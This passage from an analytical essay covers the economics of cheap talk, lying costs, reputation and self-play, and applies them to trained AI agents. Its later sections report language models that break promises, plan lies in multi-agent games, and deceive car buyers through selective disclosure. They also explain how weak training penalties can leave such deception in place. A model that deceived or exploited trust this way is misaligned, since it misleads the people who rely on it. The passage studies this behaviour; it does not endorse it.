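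Kawagoe and Takizawa's analysis illustrates the worry. They explained their results with a few simple types of player, which they chose partly based on what their subjects had done. One was a suspicious receiver who answers "I am type A" with Z and "I am type B" with Y, although no individual in their records consistently played that way. They suggest that people may have wavered between suspicion and belief.

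Crawford replies that the choice follows a general rule, under which level 0 is random in games without messages and truthful or credulous in games with them. He concedes that the evidence for the rule in games with messages is limited. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of these experiments, also ask how credulous receivers came to know what messages mean. One possible answer is that taking words literally serves them well in most of their dealings, which would make credulity a sensible habit that a biased sender exploits.

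Wang and colleagues tracked where senders looked on a screen of payoffs, which gives evidence that does not depend on the senders' choices. Senders spent about five times as long on the row for the true number as on any other row, though the receiver did not know which row that was. Senders classified as level 1 looked mostly at the payoffs for literal belief and for one step of exaggeration, while level-2 senders also looked a step further. This pattern fits reasoning that starts from the truth. But the screen did not display the bias, so senders had to compare some of the same payoffs to work it out.

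Another explanation, which doesn't depend on levels of reasoning, is that people may tell the truth because they dislike lying, so that a false statement would directly lower their payoff. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. Pairs of players shared a role and advised each other, so the researchers could read what they expected the other side to do. Each player also completed a task in which they reported private information to the experimenter, with no opponent to outguess.

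In a game about private information, for most senders who told the truth, doing so was the best response to their beliefs about receivers, although those beliefs did not match equilibrium. Honesty in a task without an opponent poorly predicted honesty in the games. Telling senders whether a round would count towards the receiver's pay had no detectable effect on their honesty, which suggests that concern for the receiver was not the main reason for it.

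These results support the idea that people reason from mistaken beliefs about each other, but they do not establish that all such reasoning starts from literal truth. Lafky and colleagues also tested a game with messages about intended actions, as in Crawford's D-Day model. They found no overcommunication in that game, although most senders still chose the best response to their beliefs.

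## When lying itself is costly

In the models so far, a false statement hurts the speaker only if the listener reacts badly to it. For many speakers, the lie itself also has a downside. A taxpayer risks a fine, a manager has to spend time falsifying the accounts, and some people simply dislike saying what is false. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds a downside of this kind, called a lying cost, to Crawford and Sobel's model.

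The sender now makes a literal claim m about the state θ, and the cost grows with the distance between the two. In Kartik's worked example, the sender's payoff is

−(y − θ − b)² − k(m − θ)²

As before, y is the receiver's action and b is the sender's bias. The parameter k scales the sender's penalty for lying. Doubling the size of a lie quadruples the penalty, and when k = 0 the model reduces to cheap talk. The receiver's payoff does not change.

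### Why almost every sender overstates

Take b = 0.1 and k = 1, and suppose that all senders told the truth and receivers believed them. A sender at 0.40 could claim 0.41 instead. That would move the action 0.01 closer to the one it wants and cut its loss from 0.0100 to 0.0081, while the penalty for lying would be only 0.0001. Because very small lies carry almost no penalty, honesty breaks down in this way however large k is.

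Receivers then expect inflation and mark claims down, so senders inflate further, until the cost of one more step matches its benefit. Let m(θ) be the claim that a sender makes in state θ, and m′(θ) the rate at which the claim rises with the state. Where receivers can work out the state exactly, the balance requires

m′(θ) = b / (k(m(θ) − θ))

Senders in higher states make higher claims, so the left side is positive. The right side must therefore be positive too, which requires the claim to exceed the truth. Only a sender at 0 reports its state accurately. The overstatement rises with the state towards b/k, here 0.1, so a sender at 0.40 claims 0.50.

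Receivers can still identify the lower states because the same claim is a bigger lie for a sender in a lower state. The penalty for claiming 0.50 is only 0.01 for a sender at 0.40, but 0.04 for a sender at 0.30. That is more than the sender at 0.30 would gain, even if the receiver took the sender's favorite action.

The system fails at the top of the scale, where senders run out of higher claims. A sender at 0.95 would have to claim 1.05. With these numbers, every sender above about 0.86 claims 1, and a receiver who hears "1" chooses the midpoint of that group, 0.93. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind remains for any finite k.

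### From a tiny cost to a large one

Kartik's formulas give the following results for a bias of 0.1. The sender's loss includes the cost of lying.

| k | Claim when the state is 0.40 | States that claim 1 | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | All | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | Above 0.62 | 0.0045 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Above 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
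| 5 | 0.42 | Above 0.97 | Below 0.00001 | 0.012 |

As k approaches zero, everybody claims the maximum. Kartik assumes that the same claim can be phrased in many ways, so receivers can still tell "it is 1" from "it is definitely 1". They learn as much from the phrasing as they would from Crawford and Sobel's two intervals. As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth.

The smallest cost in the table leaves the sender slightly worse off than cheap talk, under which it loses 0.041. The larger costs leave it better off because receivers learn more from its claims, and the sender gains more from this than it loses to the cost of lying. Lying costs can also make claims informative where cheap talk can't convey anything. With a bias of 0.3, this happens once k exceeds 0.05.

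Lying costs can also change who should decide. A receiver who let the sender choose the action would lose b², or 0.01. That is less than the 0.031 the receiver loses by listening to cheap talk, but more than the receiver loses by listening to a sender with k = 0.25. Kartik calculates that when k is at least 0.25, listening is better than handing over the decision at every level of bias.

### Why an honest sender does worse

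When k = 1, every sender above 0 exaggerates, yet receivers work out the exact state 86% of the time. If a sender at 0.40 claimed 0.40, receivers would assume the claim was inflated and infer a state of about 0.30. The sender would avoid 0.01 in lying costs, but its total loss would double from 0.02 to 0.04. Any sender who stopped exaggerating while the others continued would also be worse off, so exaggeration persists even though all of them incur lying costs.

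Like the referees' inflated praise, the claims below the cut-off deceive nobody who knows the custom. A count of false statements would still include them, and so would make the market look almost wholly dishonest.

### The sales game with a cost for lying

Suppose the seller in the sales game loses k for calling a bad car good, loses nothing for true statements, and still gains 1 from a sale.

If k is at least 1, honesty is an equilibrium. Buyers accept every car that the seller calls good, and the owner of a bad car gains nothing by lying, because the lie costs at least as much as the sale is worth. The 30% of cars that are good all sell, and buyer and seller each earn 0.3 on average.

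If k is below 1, trusting buyers would make lying profitable, so honesty is not an equilibrium. But if all owners of bad cars lied, buyers would refuse every car and the liars would pay k for nothing. Both sides therefore mix, as in the poker game:

- Owners of bad cars lie just often enough to make buyers indifferent. A car called good must be good with probability 0.5, so these owners lie 3/7 of the time.
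- Buyers accept just often enough to make these owners indifferent. If buyers accept a "good" car with probability y, a lie earns y − k, so y must equal k.

The second condition means dropping the earlier assumption that an indifferent buyer always buys. In another equilibrium, buyers would distrust anyone who called a car good, so nobody does. But this distrust is hard to justify when only owners of good cars can make the claim for free.

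| Cost k | Bad cars called good | "Good" cars that buyers accept | All cars sold | Seller's average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 10% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 50% | 30% | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 90% | 54% | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0.30 |

Raising the penalty for lying from 0.1 to 0.9 makes buyers nine times as likely to accept the seller's word but doesn't change how often sellers lie. A regulator who counted false statements would conclude that the penalty was useless until it passed 1, when lying would stop. Over the same range from 0.1 to 0.9, the number of buyers who end up with a bad car rises from 3 to 27 for every 100 cars, because more buyers believe the seller. They lose nothing on average, because they also get more good cars.

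Credulous buyers make the penalty less effective. If a share q of buyers always believe the word "good", a seller who lies earns at least q before the penalty. If the penalty is below q, every owner of a bad car still lies, and sophisticated buyers keep refusing to buy.

### Where the cost comes from

When the cost comes from random audits, k is an expected value. If auditors catch one lie in ten, a fine worth five sales gives a k of only 0.5.

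Evidence that people dislike lying comes from experiments, including a well-known set by the economist Uri Gneezy (2005), in which people gave up money rather than mislead someone. This dislike need not grow smoothly with the size of the lie, although Kartik's formula assumes it does. Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I lie to you?*, argue that Gneezy's data fit a population of two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. If they are right, a small change in the stakes would not change most people's behaviour.

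A speaker may also care less about the words than about their effect on the listener. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) set the cost at a number α times the distance between the belief that a message produces and the belief that the sender's expected message would have produced. A lie that everyone sees through therefore has no cost.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, this cost acts like a reduction in the sender's bias. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, the intervals are those of a sender with bias b − α/2. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the sender can use three intervals instead of two. At α = 0.2 it can reveal the state exactly, which Kartik's sender never does. Part of this difference comes from the shape of the cost. Eilat and Neeman's cost applies at its full rate from the first small step away from the truth, while Kartik's squared cost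 adds almost nothing for that step. A cost of 2b or more per unit of literal exaggeration would also support honesty.

Tying the cost to beliefs matters more in the sales game. Suppose the seller's cost of lying is α times the amount by which the lie raises the buyer's probability that the car is good above what it should have been. At α = 1, honesty is an equilibrium, as it is with a literal lying cost of 1. But raising α further doesn't make the buyer better off in the equilibrium that is best for the seller. At α = 2, the seller can follow the 3/7 rule from Bayesian persuasion, which leaves the buyer with no gain on average, and incur no lying cost because the buyer expects it. A very high cost of this kind ensures that the seller keeps to the established custom, even if that custom is to recommend some bad cars. Honesty remains an equilibrium, but the seller would not choose it.

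Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, put both kinds of cost into one model and ask which a regulator should raise. They assume that even the literally correct message can misdescribe the facts, as when a job applicant's grades overstate or understate their ability. A heavy cost for departing from the literal message reduces exaggeration, but it also makes the sender pass on the errors built into the language. A heavy cost for misleading the receiver makes the sender correct for those errors but exaggerate more, by an amount the receiver can predict and subtract. In their model, the least costly way to get nearly full information combines a high cost of deception with some tolerance for literal untruth. Unlike in Kartik's model, the scale has no top, so senders never run out of higher claims.

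### "6 is the new 5"

A laboratory experiment on competing promises shows inflation of this sort among people. In Casella, Kartik and colleagues' *Communication in context*, a sender first made a receiver a nonbinding offer, "I will give you x dollars". If the receiver agreed to play, the sender decided how to divide $10 between them. If the receiver refused, each got $2. In one version the receiver heard from one sender, and in the other the receiver heard from two and could play with only one. Casella and colleagues ran eight rounds with 189 New York University students, and a single round online for a tenth of the money.

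| Average offer (out of 10) | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first round | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Laboratory, all rounds | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Online | 4.75 | 5.15 |

Competition led senders to promise more, but it had no statistically significant effect on the average amount senders were willing to hand over, the amount receivers expected, or how often receivers agreed to play. Receivers discounted the larger promises but did not dismiss them entirely.

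An offer of 6 also meant something different when two senders competed. Lone senders rarely offered 6, and more than half of those who did planned to give nothing, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who offered 6 under competition. In the laboratory, receivers who heard a competitive offer of 6 most often expected 5, the same as after an offer of 5 from a lone sender. Some competing senders offered 7, but they gave little.

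Casella and colleagues explain the pattern with two kinds of sender, those who always keep their word and those who give nothing regardless of what they promised. An honest sender with no rival has no reason to offer more than the customary 5, so a higher offer looks suspicious. Competition gives honest senders a reason to offer more, and liars then make the same higher offers. If five in six senders who offer 6 keep their word, the offer is worth 5 on average, the same as an offer of 5 that only honest senders make. The explanation depends on a cost of lying, which ties offers to their literal meaning. If senders cared only about disappointing the receiver, any number could have come to mean a fair split.

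The evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. In the laboratory, senders without a competitor offered 6 in only 32 of 312 decisions. Online, offers rose less, and receivers who were offered 6 by a competing sender most often expected 6.

### Penalties for a trained agent

A language model has no accounts to falsify, so a developer who wants to penalize lying has to do it in training, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a checker finds a false statement. As with the audits, a penalty of 5 amounts to a k of only 0.5 if the checker catches one lie in ten. Against a frozen buyer that accepts every car described as "good", the advantage d of lying about a bad car is still 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training makes lying more frequent until the agent lies about every bad car. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 10 to reverse this.

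A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also act as a cost of lying, if that model is mostly honest. Suppose it lies about a bad car with probability p₀, the drift penalty has weight β, and the lie brings an extra reward d. With the usual form of this penalty, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each message, the best lying rate p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × e^(d/β)

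If the starting model lies 1% of the time and d is 1, the trained agent lies 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Unlike Kartik's lying cost, which depends on how far a message is from the truth, this penalty depends on how unusual the message was for the starting model. The penalty is therefore small for misleading phrases that the starting model already used often.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model rate the honesty of five untrained models in bargaining games where one side knew both sides' price limits. On their scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. The informed models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They rarely told a plain lie, so a checker that looked only for false statements would have found little to penalize.

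The same thing happens in a used-car test described in *The Point of No Return* (2026). A model playing the seller knows the car's defects, and a buyer asks about them one at a time, for instance whether the transmission slips. When the model deceives the buyer, it often does so by disclosing selectively, playing a defect down or giving evasive reassurance.

Whether senders benefit from avoiding lies through silence or vagueness depends on the receivers. Kartik extends his model to let senders stay silent or make vague statements, which carry no lying costs as long as they are true. The equilibrium survives if receivers assume the worst about whatever is left unsaid, as buyers do when unravelling is complete. If receivers give vague senders the benefit of the doubt, senders can still gain from being vague.

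A developer can try to close this gap by penalizing what the listener comes to believe. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), with a model that tried to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Another model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house's features, and the penalty measured how much less accurate those beliefs became during the conversation. Across four kinds of dialogue, this measure correlated more strongly with people's ratings of deceptiveness (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61).

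After training against this measure, the model averaged 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the same model. It also scored lower on the task itself, 0.40 against 0.53. Honesty may not explain all of that drop, since another version, trained only for task success with a different algorithm, also scored 0.40.

The buyer in these conversations was naive and was not told to suspect the seller, so the penalty is a direct check on exploiting trust. It would also punish harmless exaggeration that an experienced buyer would discount, and the results do not show how the trained seller would do with buyers who already expect sellers to exaggerate.

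## Reputation, repeated dealings and rewards for single episodes

A seller who doesn't mind lying and faces no fine may still tell the truth to keep future customers. The one-round sales game leaves this motive out. Suppose the seller offers one car after another, each good with probability 0.3. Buyers learn a car's quality after someone buys it, and every later buyer knows whether the seller has ever lied.

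### When one lie ends all trust

Suppose buyers believe a seller until its first lie and ignore what it says after that. An honest seller earns an average of 0.3 per car, because the good cars sell. A seller that calls a bad car good earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards.

The choice between them depends on how much the seller values later sales. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the present value of a payoff of 1 from the next car. A payoff of 1 from the car after that has a present value of δ², and so on. The honest earnings that a liar gives up therefore add up to 0.3δ/(1 − δ), and honesty about a bad car pays if

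0.3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

This requires δ to be at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77. One can also read δ as the probability of another sale. The seller then expects δ/(1 − δ) further sales, and stays honest only if that number is at least about 3.3.

If we count later sales, the advantage d of the lie over the truth falls from 1 to 1 − 0.3δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, d is −1.7, so training on the whole stream of sales would make the lie rarer.

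Credulous buyers weaken this effect, because they go on buying from a known liar. If they make up a share q of all buyers, an exposed seller still earns q per car by calling everything good. A lie then costs only 0.3 − q per later car, and the condition becomes

(0.3 − q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

| Credulous share q | Loss per later car after a lie | Smallest δ that supports honesty | Further sales the seller must expect |
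|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.3 or more | None | None | No number is enough |

Patience makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If sophisticated buyers never believe the seller, the seller has no trust to protect, so permanent babbling is an equilibrium at every value of the discount factor δ.

### A reward that ends with the conversation

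A developer who scores each conversation separately sets δ to zero, because the reward doesn't count customers lost later. Liu and colleagues rewarded their catalogue buyer one negotiation at a time. Reinforcement-learning software often has its own discount factor, but this only weights steps within an episode, the stretch of interaction that receives one score. If the episode ends with the sale, even a discount factor of 0.99 gives the agent no reason to protect later sales.

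Longer episodes discourage deception, except near the end. Suppose a developer scores an agent on its total sales over ten cars, and the simulated buyers trust it until they catch a lie. The agent does best to be honest about the first eight cars and to call the tenth good whatever its quality. If the ninth car is bad, lying about it gains one sale but loses the sale of the tenth, so the total is the same either way. This policy averages 3.7 sales, compared with 3 for complete honesty.

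If rational buyers knew the tenth car was the last, they would not believe the seller's claim about it. The seller would then have no trust to lose by lying about the ninth, so buyers would doubt that claim too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier car, back to the first. This reasoning cannot start if nobody knows which sale will be the last.

### Building trust in order to spend it

So far the buyers have known what the seller wants. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's actions. An opponent then has a reason to behave like a friend, because giving accurate and valuable information makes it credible, and it may later exploit that credibility with a lie.

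A two-car version of the sales game shows the mechanism. Suppose 40% of sellers always tell the truth and the rest are opportunists, who care only about sales. The second sale is worth 2 to the seller instead of 1, the buyers' payoffs stay the same, and nobody discounts the future. An opportunist will call the second car good whether or not it is. The second buyer therefore believes "good" only if she thinks the probability that the seller is truthful is at least 4/7.

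In equilibrium, an opportunist with a bad first car admits the fault half the time. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the seller is truthful from 0.4 to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 4/7

That is just enough to make the second buyer indifferent, and this buyer accepts a car called "good" half the time. An opportunist who admits the first car's fault therefore earns an average of 1 from the second sale, the same as from lying about the first car. The first buyer accepts a car called "good" because the claim is true 59% of the time.

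Only an admission against the seller's interest builds trust here. If the first car is good, both kinds of seller say so, the second buyer learns nothing about the seller, and no second sale follows. Even after an admission, three sellers in seven are opportunists who will lie if the second car is bad. An honest record in small matters is therefore weak evidence of honesty when more is at stake.

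Trust can also rise and fall repeatedly. *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time* (Mell, 2015) models a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones, each following a simple behavioural rule. Under certain conditions, the long-lived player builds up its reputation when it is below a cut-off and exploits it when it is above, so the reputation oscillates around the cut-off.

### What public records can support

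Online customers may never buy from the same seller twice, so they rely on earlier customers' reports. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2024) ask how much credibility a record of these reports can give a patient seller. They find that publishing all the feedback often wastes trust, and that a coarser summary can avoid this.

Mistaken reviews are one source of waste. In a 2017 version of the paper, Best and Quigley consider reviews that report a product's quality correctly with probability r. To deter lies, buyers must respond to a bad review by ignoring the seller for long enough to cost it 1/r, since a lie attracts a bad review only with probability r. But honest sellers of good products also get bad reviews, with probability 1 − r, and buyers cannot tell the difference. With the sales game's odds, the seller's average payoff is

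0.3 × (2r − 1)/r

This is 0.3 when reviews are always right, 0.27 when they are right 90% of the time and 0.2 when they are right 75% of the time.

Even with perfect reviews, the seller could not profit from the 3/7 rule, which earns 0.6 with commitment. The rule requires the seller to recommend some bad cars and not others. Without commitment, the seller will do this only if both choices are equally profitable, so buyers must punish each false recommendation enough to cancel the gain from it. This leaves the seller with 0.3, the payoff from honesty.

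Best and Quigley describe a way around this that uses a coin and a cup. In the sales game, the seller would draw a random number, which serves as the coin, before learning the car's quality and leave it under a cup until after the sale. A rule allows the seller to recommend a bad car only if the number falls in the lowest 3/7 of the range. Buyers can check afterwards whether the seller followed the rule, and need not punish it for recommendations that the rule allows. With perfect reviews, this restores the full 0.6.

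A rating system can achieve nearly the same result with imperfect reviews. The site gives the seller a good rating for a long run of sales and then counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed period, during which buyers ignore the seller. Honest mistakes average out over a long run, so a seller who behaves as expected almost always passes. Buyers see only the current rating and don't know when the next count is due. A seller with few bad reviews so far can lie just before the count and still pass, and a buyer who knew the seller was in that position would stop listening.

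Such a system can support full honesty, but also rules that suit the seller better, including the 3/7 rule. Best and Quigley also cite evidence from finance. In 2002 a self-regulating body for US securities dealers required brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices began to respond more strongly to them.

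### Reputations for scruples and for keeping promises

Buyers may also be unsure how much a seller dislikes lying. Pei (2023) analyses this case in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, using the same payoffs as the sales game. Each new buyer sees every past recommendation and what the product was really like. If everyone knows the seller's lying cost, the seller's average payoff can never exceed 0.3, however patient the seller is.

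The limit rises if buyers think that the seller might have a higher lying cost than it does. Let c be the highest cost they consider possible, and assume it is below 1, so that every type of seller would lie to a trusting buyer. A very patient seller with no lying cost can then earn up to

0.3 × [1 + c / (0.6 + 0.4c)]

This gives 0.49 when c is 0.5 and 0.58 when c is 0.9, and approaches the commitment payoff of 0.6 as c approaches 1. The probability that buyers attach to the scrupulous type does not affect the limit, because a patient seller loses little by taking a long time to build its reputation.

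In the equilibrium Pei constructs, the seller at first sometimes admits that a product is bad and sometimes lies about it. Admissions improve its reputation and lies damage it, while buyers keep following its advice. They have only just enough reason to follow it, so they gain nothing on average during this phase. A reputation can therefore restore the seller's power to persuade without giving buyers the benefits of honesty.

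Promises about future conduct work differently from claims about facts. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies a firm that tells customers what it will do. The customers see only whether it kept its word in the past. In the paper's example, high-quality service is cheap for the firm in half the periods and expensive in the rest. A reputation for always giving high quality would earn the firm an average of 0, while a reputation for keeping its word would earn 0.5, because the firm can limit its promises of high quality to the periods when it is cheap.

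Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm can secure nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if customers think it might be a type that keeps its promises whenever it can. The result requires that each action is sometimes the only one available, and that the firm usually knows what it can do when it makes the promise. It still holds if the record of kept promises contains errors. It can fail if customers see the firm's whole history of promises and actions, because a self-interested firm may then have to make the same promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep them.

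The result also fails when the customer's payoff depends on a fact that only the firm knows, as in the sales game. A record of kept promises might make a seller's promise of a refund credible, but this theorem does not show that it would make the seller's description of a car credible.

### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Permanent distrust hurts the buyer as well as the seller. After a lie, both earn nothing, although a return to honesty would bring each 0.3 per car. Two parties who deal regularly would be tempted to start again, and a seller who expects forgiveness has less reason to be honest.

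Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, therefore exclude agreements in which both sides would at some point gain by switching to another part of the same agreement. They prove that the remaining agreements cannot bring the receiver close to the payoff from full honesty if interests conflict in some states and each state calls for a different action.

One of their examples is equivalent to the sales game, and we can work out the limit as follows. Let B and S be the buyer's and seller's average payoffs in normal dealings. If every good car sells, B + S = 0.6, because each bad car that sells just moves 1 from the buyer to the seller. During a punishment, the seller tells the truth, while the buyer believes it with probability w and otherwise refuses to buy.

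- The buyer earns 0.3w during the punishment. This must be at least B, or both sides would prefer to cancel it.
- The seller could earn w during the punishment by calling every car good. This must be less than S, or the punishment would not deter it.

Together these conditions require B to be less than 0.3S. Since S is 0.6 − B, the buyer's payoff must be below about 0.14, less than half of what full honesty would give. In the agreements that Kivinen and Kuzmics construct, the seller tells the truth and the buyer knowingly accepts some bad cars in return. With these numbers, the buyer has to accept more than 23% of the bad cars.

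Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that each side can see the other's full strategy after every round, though they argue that seeing the facts, the messages and the actions would be almost enough. The result does not apply to strangers who each buy once, because they cannot negotiate as a group.

### What a trained agent would need

For reputation to make honesty the best policy for a trained agent, several things must hold at once.

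For reputation to keep sellers honest, buyers must discover lies. If they discover only half of them, the expected loss from a lie halves, and the smallest δ that supports honesty in the sales game rises from 0.77 to 0.87. If they discover one in ten, it rises to 0.97. Some lies are hard to discover. A customer who is told that no cheaper price was available may never learn that one was.

Reputation deters deception only if the agent's identity also persists. A seller who can return under a new name loses nothing by cheating if buyers trust newcomers. If buyers distrust newcomers for this reason, honest newcomers suffer too. Many shops can use the same language model under different names, so one agent can easily have many names.

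Reputation deters lying only if partners share what they learn or meet the agent often enough to rely on their own experience. Suppose a seller has ten regular customers, each sale goes to one of them at random, and a cheated customer tells nobody. The seller then loses only a tenth of its future trade by lying, and honesty requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.97. Customers who never consult a public record are no better protected than credulous ones. If 30% of customers never check the record, lying is more profitable than honesty however patient the seller is.

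Finally, the reward must reflect later losses, which it cannot do if a developer scores each conversation in isolation. The developer could instead score a long series of linked sales, or subtract an estimate of lost future trade from the reward for each conversation.

### Language models that make and break promises

Two studies from 2026 measured whether language models do what they say they will do. Both tested existing models without training them, so neither shows what training on long-run rewards would do.

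In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games, played in groups of three to five. In the diner's dilemma, for example, each player chooses a cheap or an expensive dish, and the group splits the bill equally. The prompt contained every player's public announcement, including the model's own, followed by a question about what the model would actually do.

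On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it could gain only at the group's expense. Nobody could retaliate in a later round, so fear of losing trust cannot explain the lower rate.

These broken promises are not lies in Sobel's sense, because the researchers had chosen the announcements. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 of them and found that most models usually did not acknowledge breaking a promise. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the promise into account without mentioning it.

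In the other study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models chose their own announcements and met the same partners again. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it received these ratings before its next plan. The study covered 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 runs of each.

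The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke in the first and tenth rounds, in groups made up of a single model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| Public goods (paying into a shared pool) | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |
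| Tragedy of the commons (fishing a shared lake) | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must bear a cost) | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| El Farol (a bar that is fun only when uncrowded) | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |

The rates fell sharply in some games, as they would if agents were learning to protect their credibility, but the first round is a poor baseline because its instructions described a single game and did not mention that others would follow. The private plans show that many broken announcements were lies. In the groups that broke the most announcements, agents had already planned more than 90% of the breaches.

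Honest announcements did not always bring cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, while a lone player who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. If one expensive order ended cooperation for good, players with a δ of at least 0.79 would do best to keep ordering the cheap dish. The Claude agents instead ordered the expensive dish almost every time and earned 2 throughout, though they began to announce these orders truthfully. The Llama agents earned almost 3 each even though they broke nearly every announcement, saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

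In the public goods game, each player earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone cooperates fully. The GPT agents became truthful but earned only 5.03 in the last round, so they were mostly announcing that they would give little or nothing. The Claude agents' earnings rose from 5 to 6.07 as their announcements became more reliable, which is closer to the result that reputation models give reason to hope for.

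Memory did not protect every agent in mixed groups. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced its choice first scored an average of 0.02 when grouped with four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. When grouped with four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. These gaps were present from the first round through the tenth. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk.

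Another explanation is that Llama favoured the cheap dish, since it also ordered that dish in its own groups after hearing everyone announce the expensive one. Llama agents were also not always at a disadvantage. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, they earned 2.85 more on average than the GPT agents.

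## What learning reaches when the partner also learns

Buyers who can't look up a particular seller's reputation can still protect themselves by learning from many purchases how often cars described as "good" are good. A seller training with such buyers faces partners that adapt to its behaviour, so the same behaviour earns different rewards at different times.

### Best against one opponent, or safe against all

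In the one-bet poker game, a bettor trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes. The bettor learns to bluff with every weak hand if the opponent folds to every bet, and never to bluff if the opponent always calls. The table gives the bettor's average winnings per deal.

| Bettor's policy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
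| Bluffs with every weak hand | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bluffs with half of them (equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The last column shows how much less a policy earns, on average, against the opponent who does best against it than equilibrium play would earn. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as a standard measure for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The same reasoning applies to the poker game because the players' winnings always add up to the pot.

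Each of the two trained bettors earns 1.00 against the opponent it practised on and 0.50 once the opponent adjusts. The equilibrium bettor gives up some profit against weak opponents, but no opponent can push its winnings below 0.75. It still bluffs with half of its weak hands, so a policy that holds up against an adapting opponent need not be honest and only avoids deceiving in ways that a competent opponent could punish.

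### What self-play guarantees

Developers look for such policies with self-play, training an agent against copies of itself so that its partner improves as it does. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) notes that in two-player games where the players' winnings always add up to the same total, self-play that reaches an equilibrium produces a strategy that performs well against any later opponent.

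Reaching the equilibrium is harder. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess, but can cycle when some information is hidden. In the poker game, if the bettor bluffs often, the opponent learns to call. The bettor then learns to stop bluffing, and the opponent goes back to folding.

When both players learn, often only the average of the policies each one tries converges. Garrido-Merchán simulated matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each learner played the best response to its opponent's past choices. After 20,000 rounds, each had chosen heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium of one half. But in every round, each learner's policy was to play one side for certain, so an opponent who knew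 that policy could win every time.

A gentler learning rule did no better in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Over 2,000 rounds, one player's probability of playing rock drifted from 0.40 to 0.14. This drift wasn't visible in the average reward because the two players' policies were rotating together. The last version of an agent trained this way can therefore be easy to exploit even when its average policy over the training run is at the equilibrium. Developers can release that average policy instead, or use algorithms designed to make the final policy converge.

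Another approach, population training, keeps a growing collection of policies. The algorithm finds a good mixture of the existing ones, trains a new policy as a best response to that mixture, and adds it to the collection. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) compared one such method with self-play in a small zero-sum game where an adversary chooses a hidden goal. The equilibrium requires the adversary to choose at random, but the self-play agents cycled between nearly predictable strategies.

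### Why the guarantee fails when interests partly conflict

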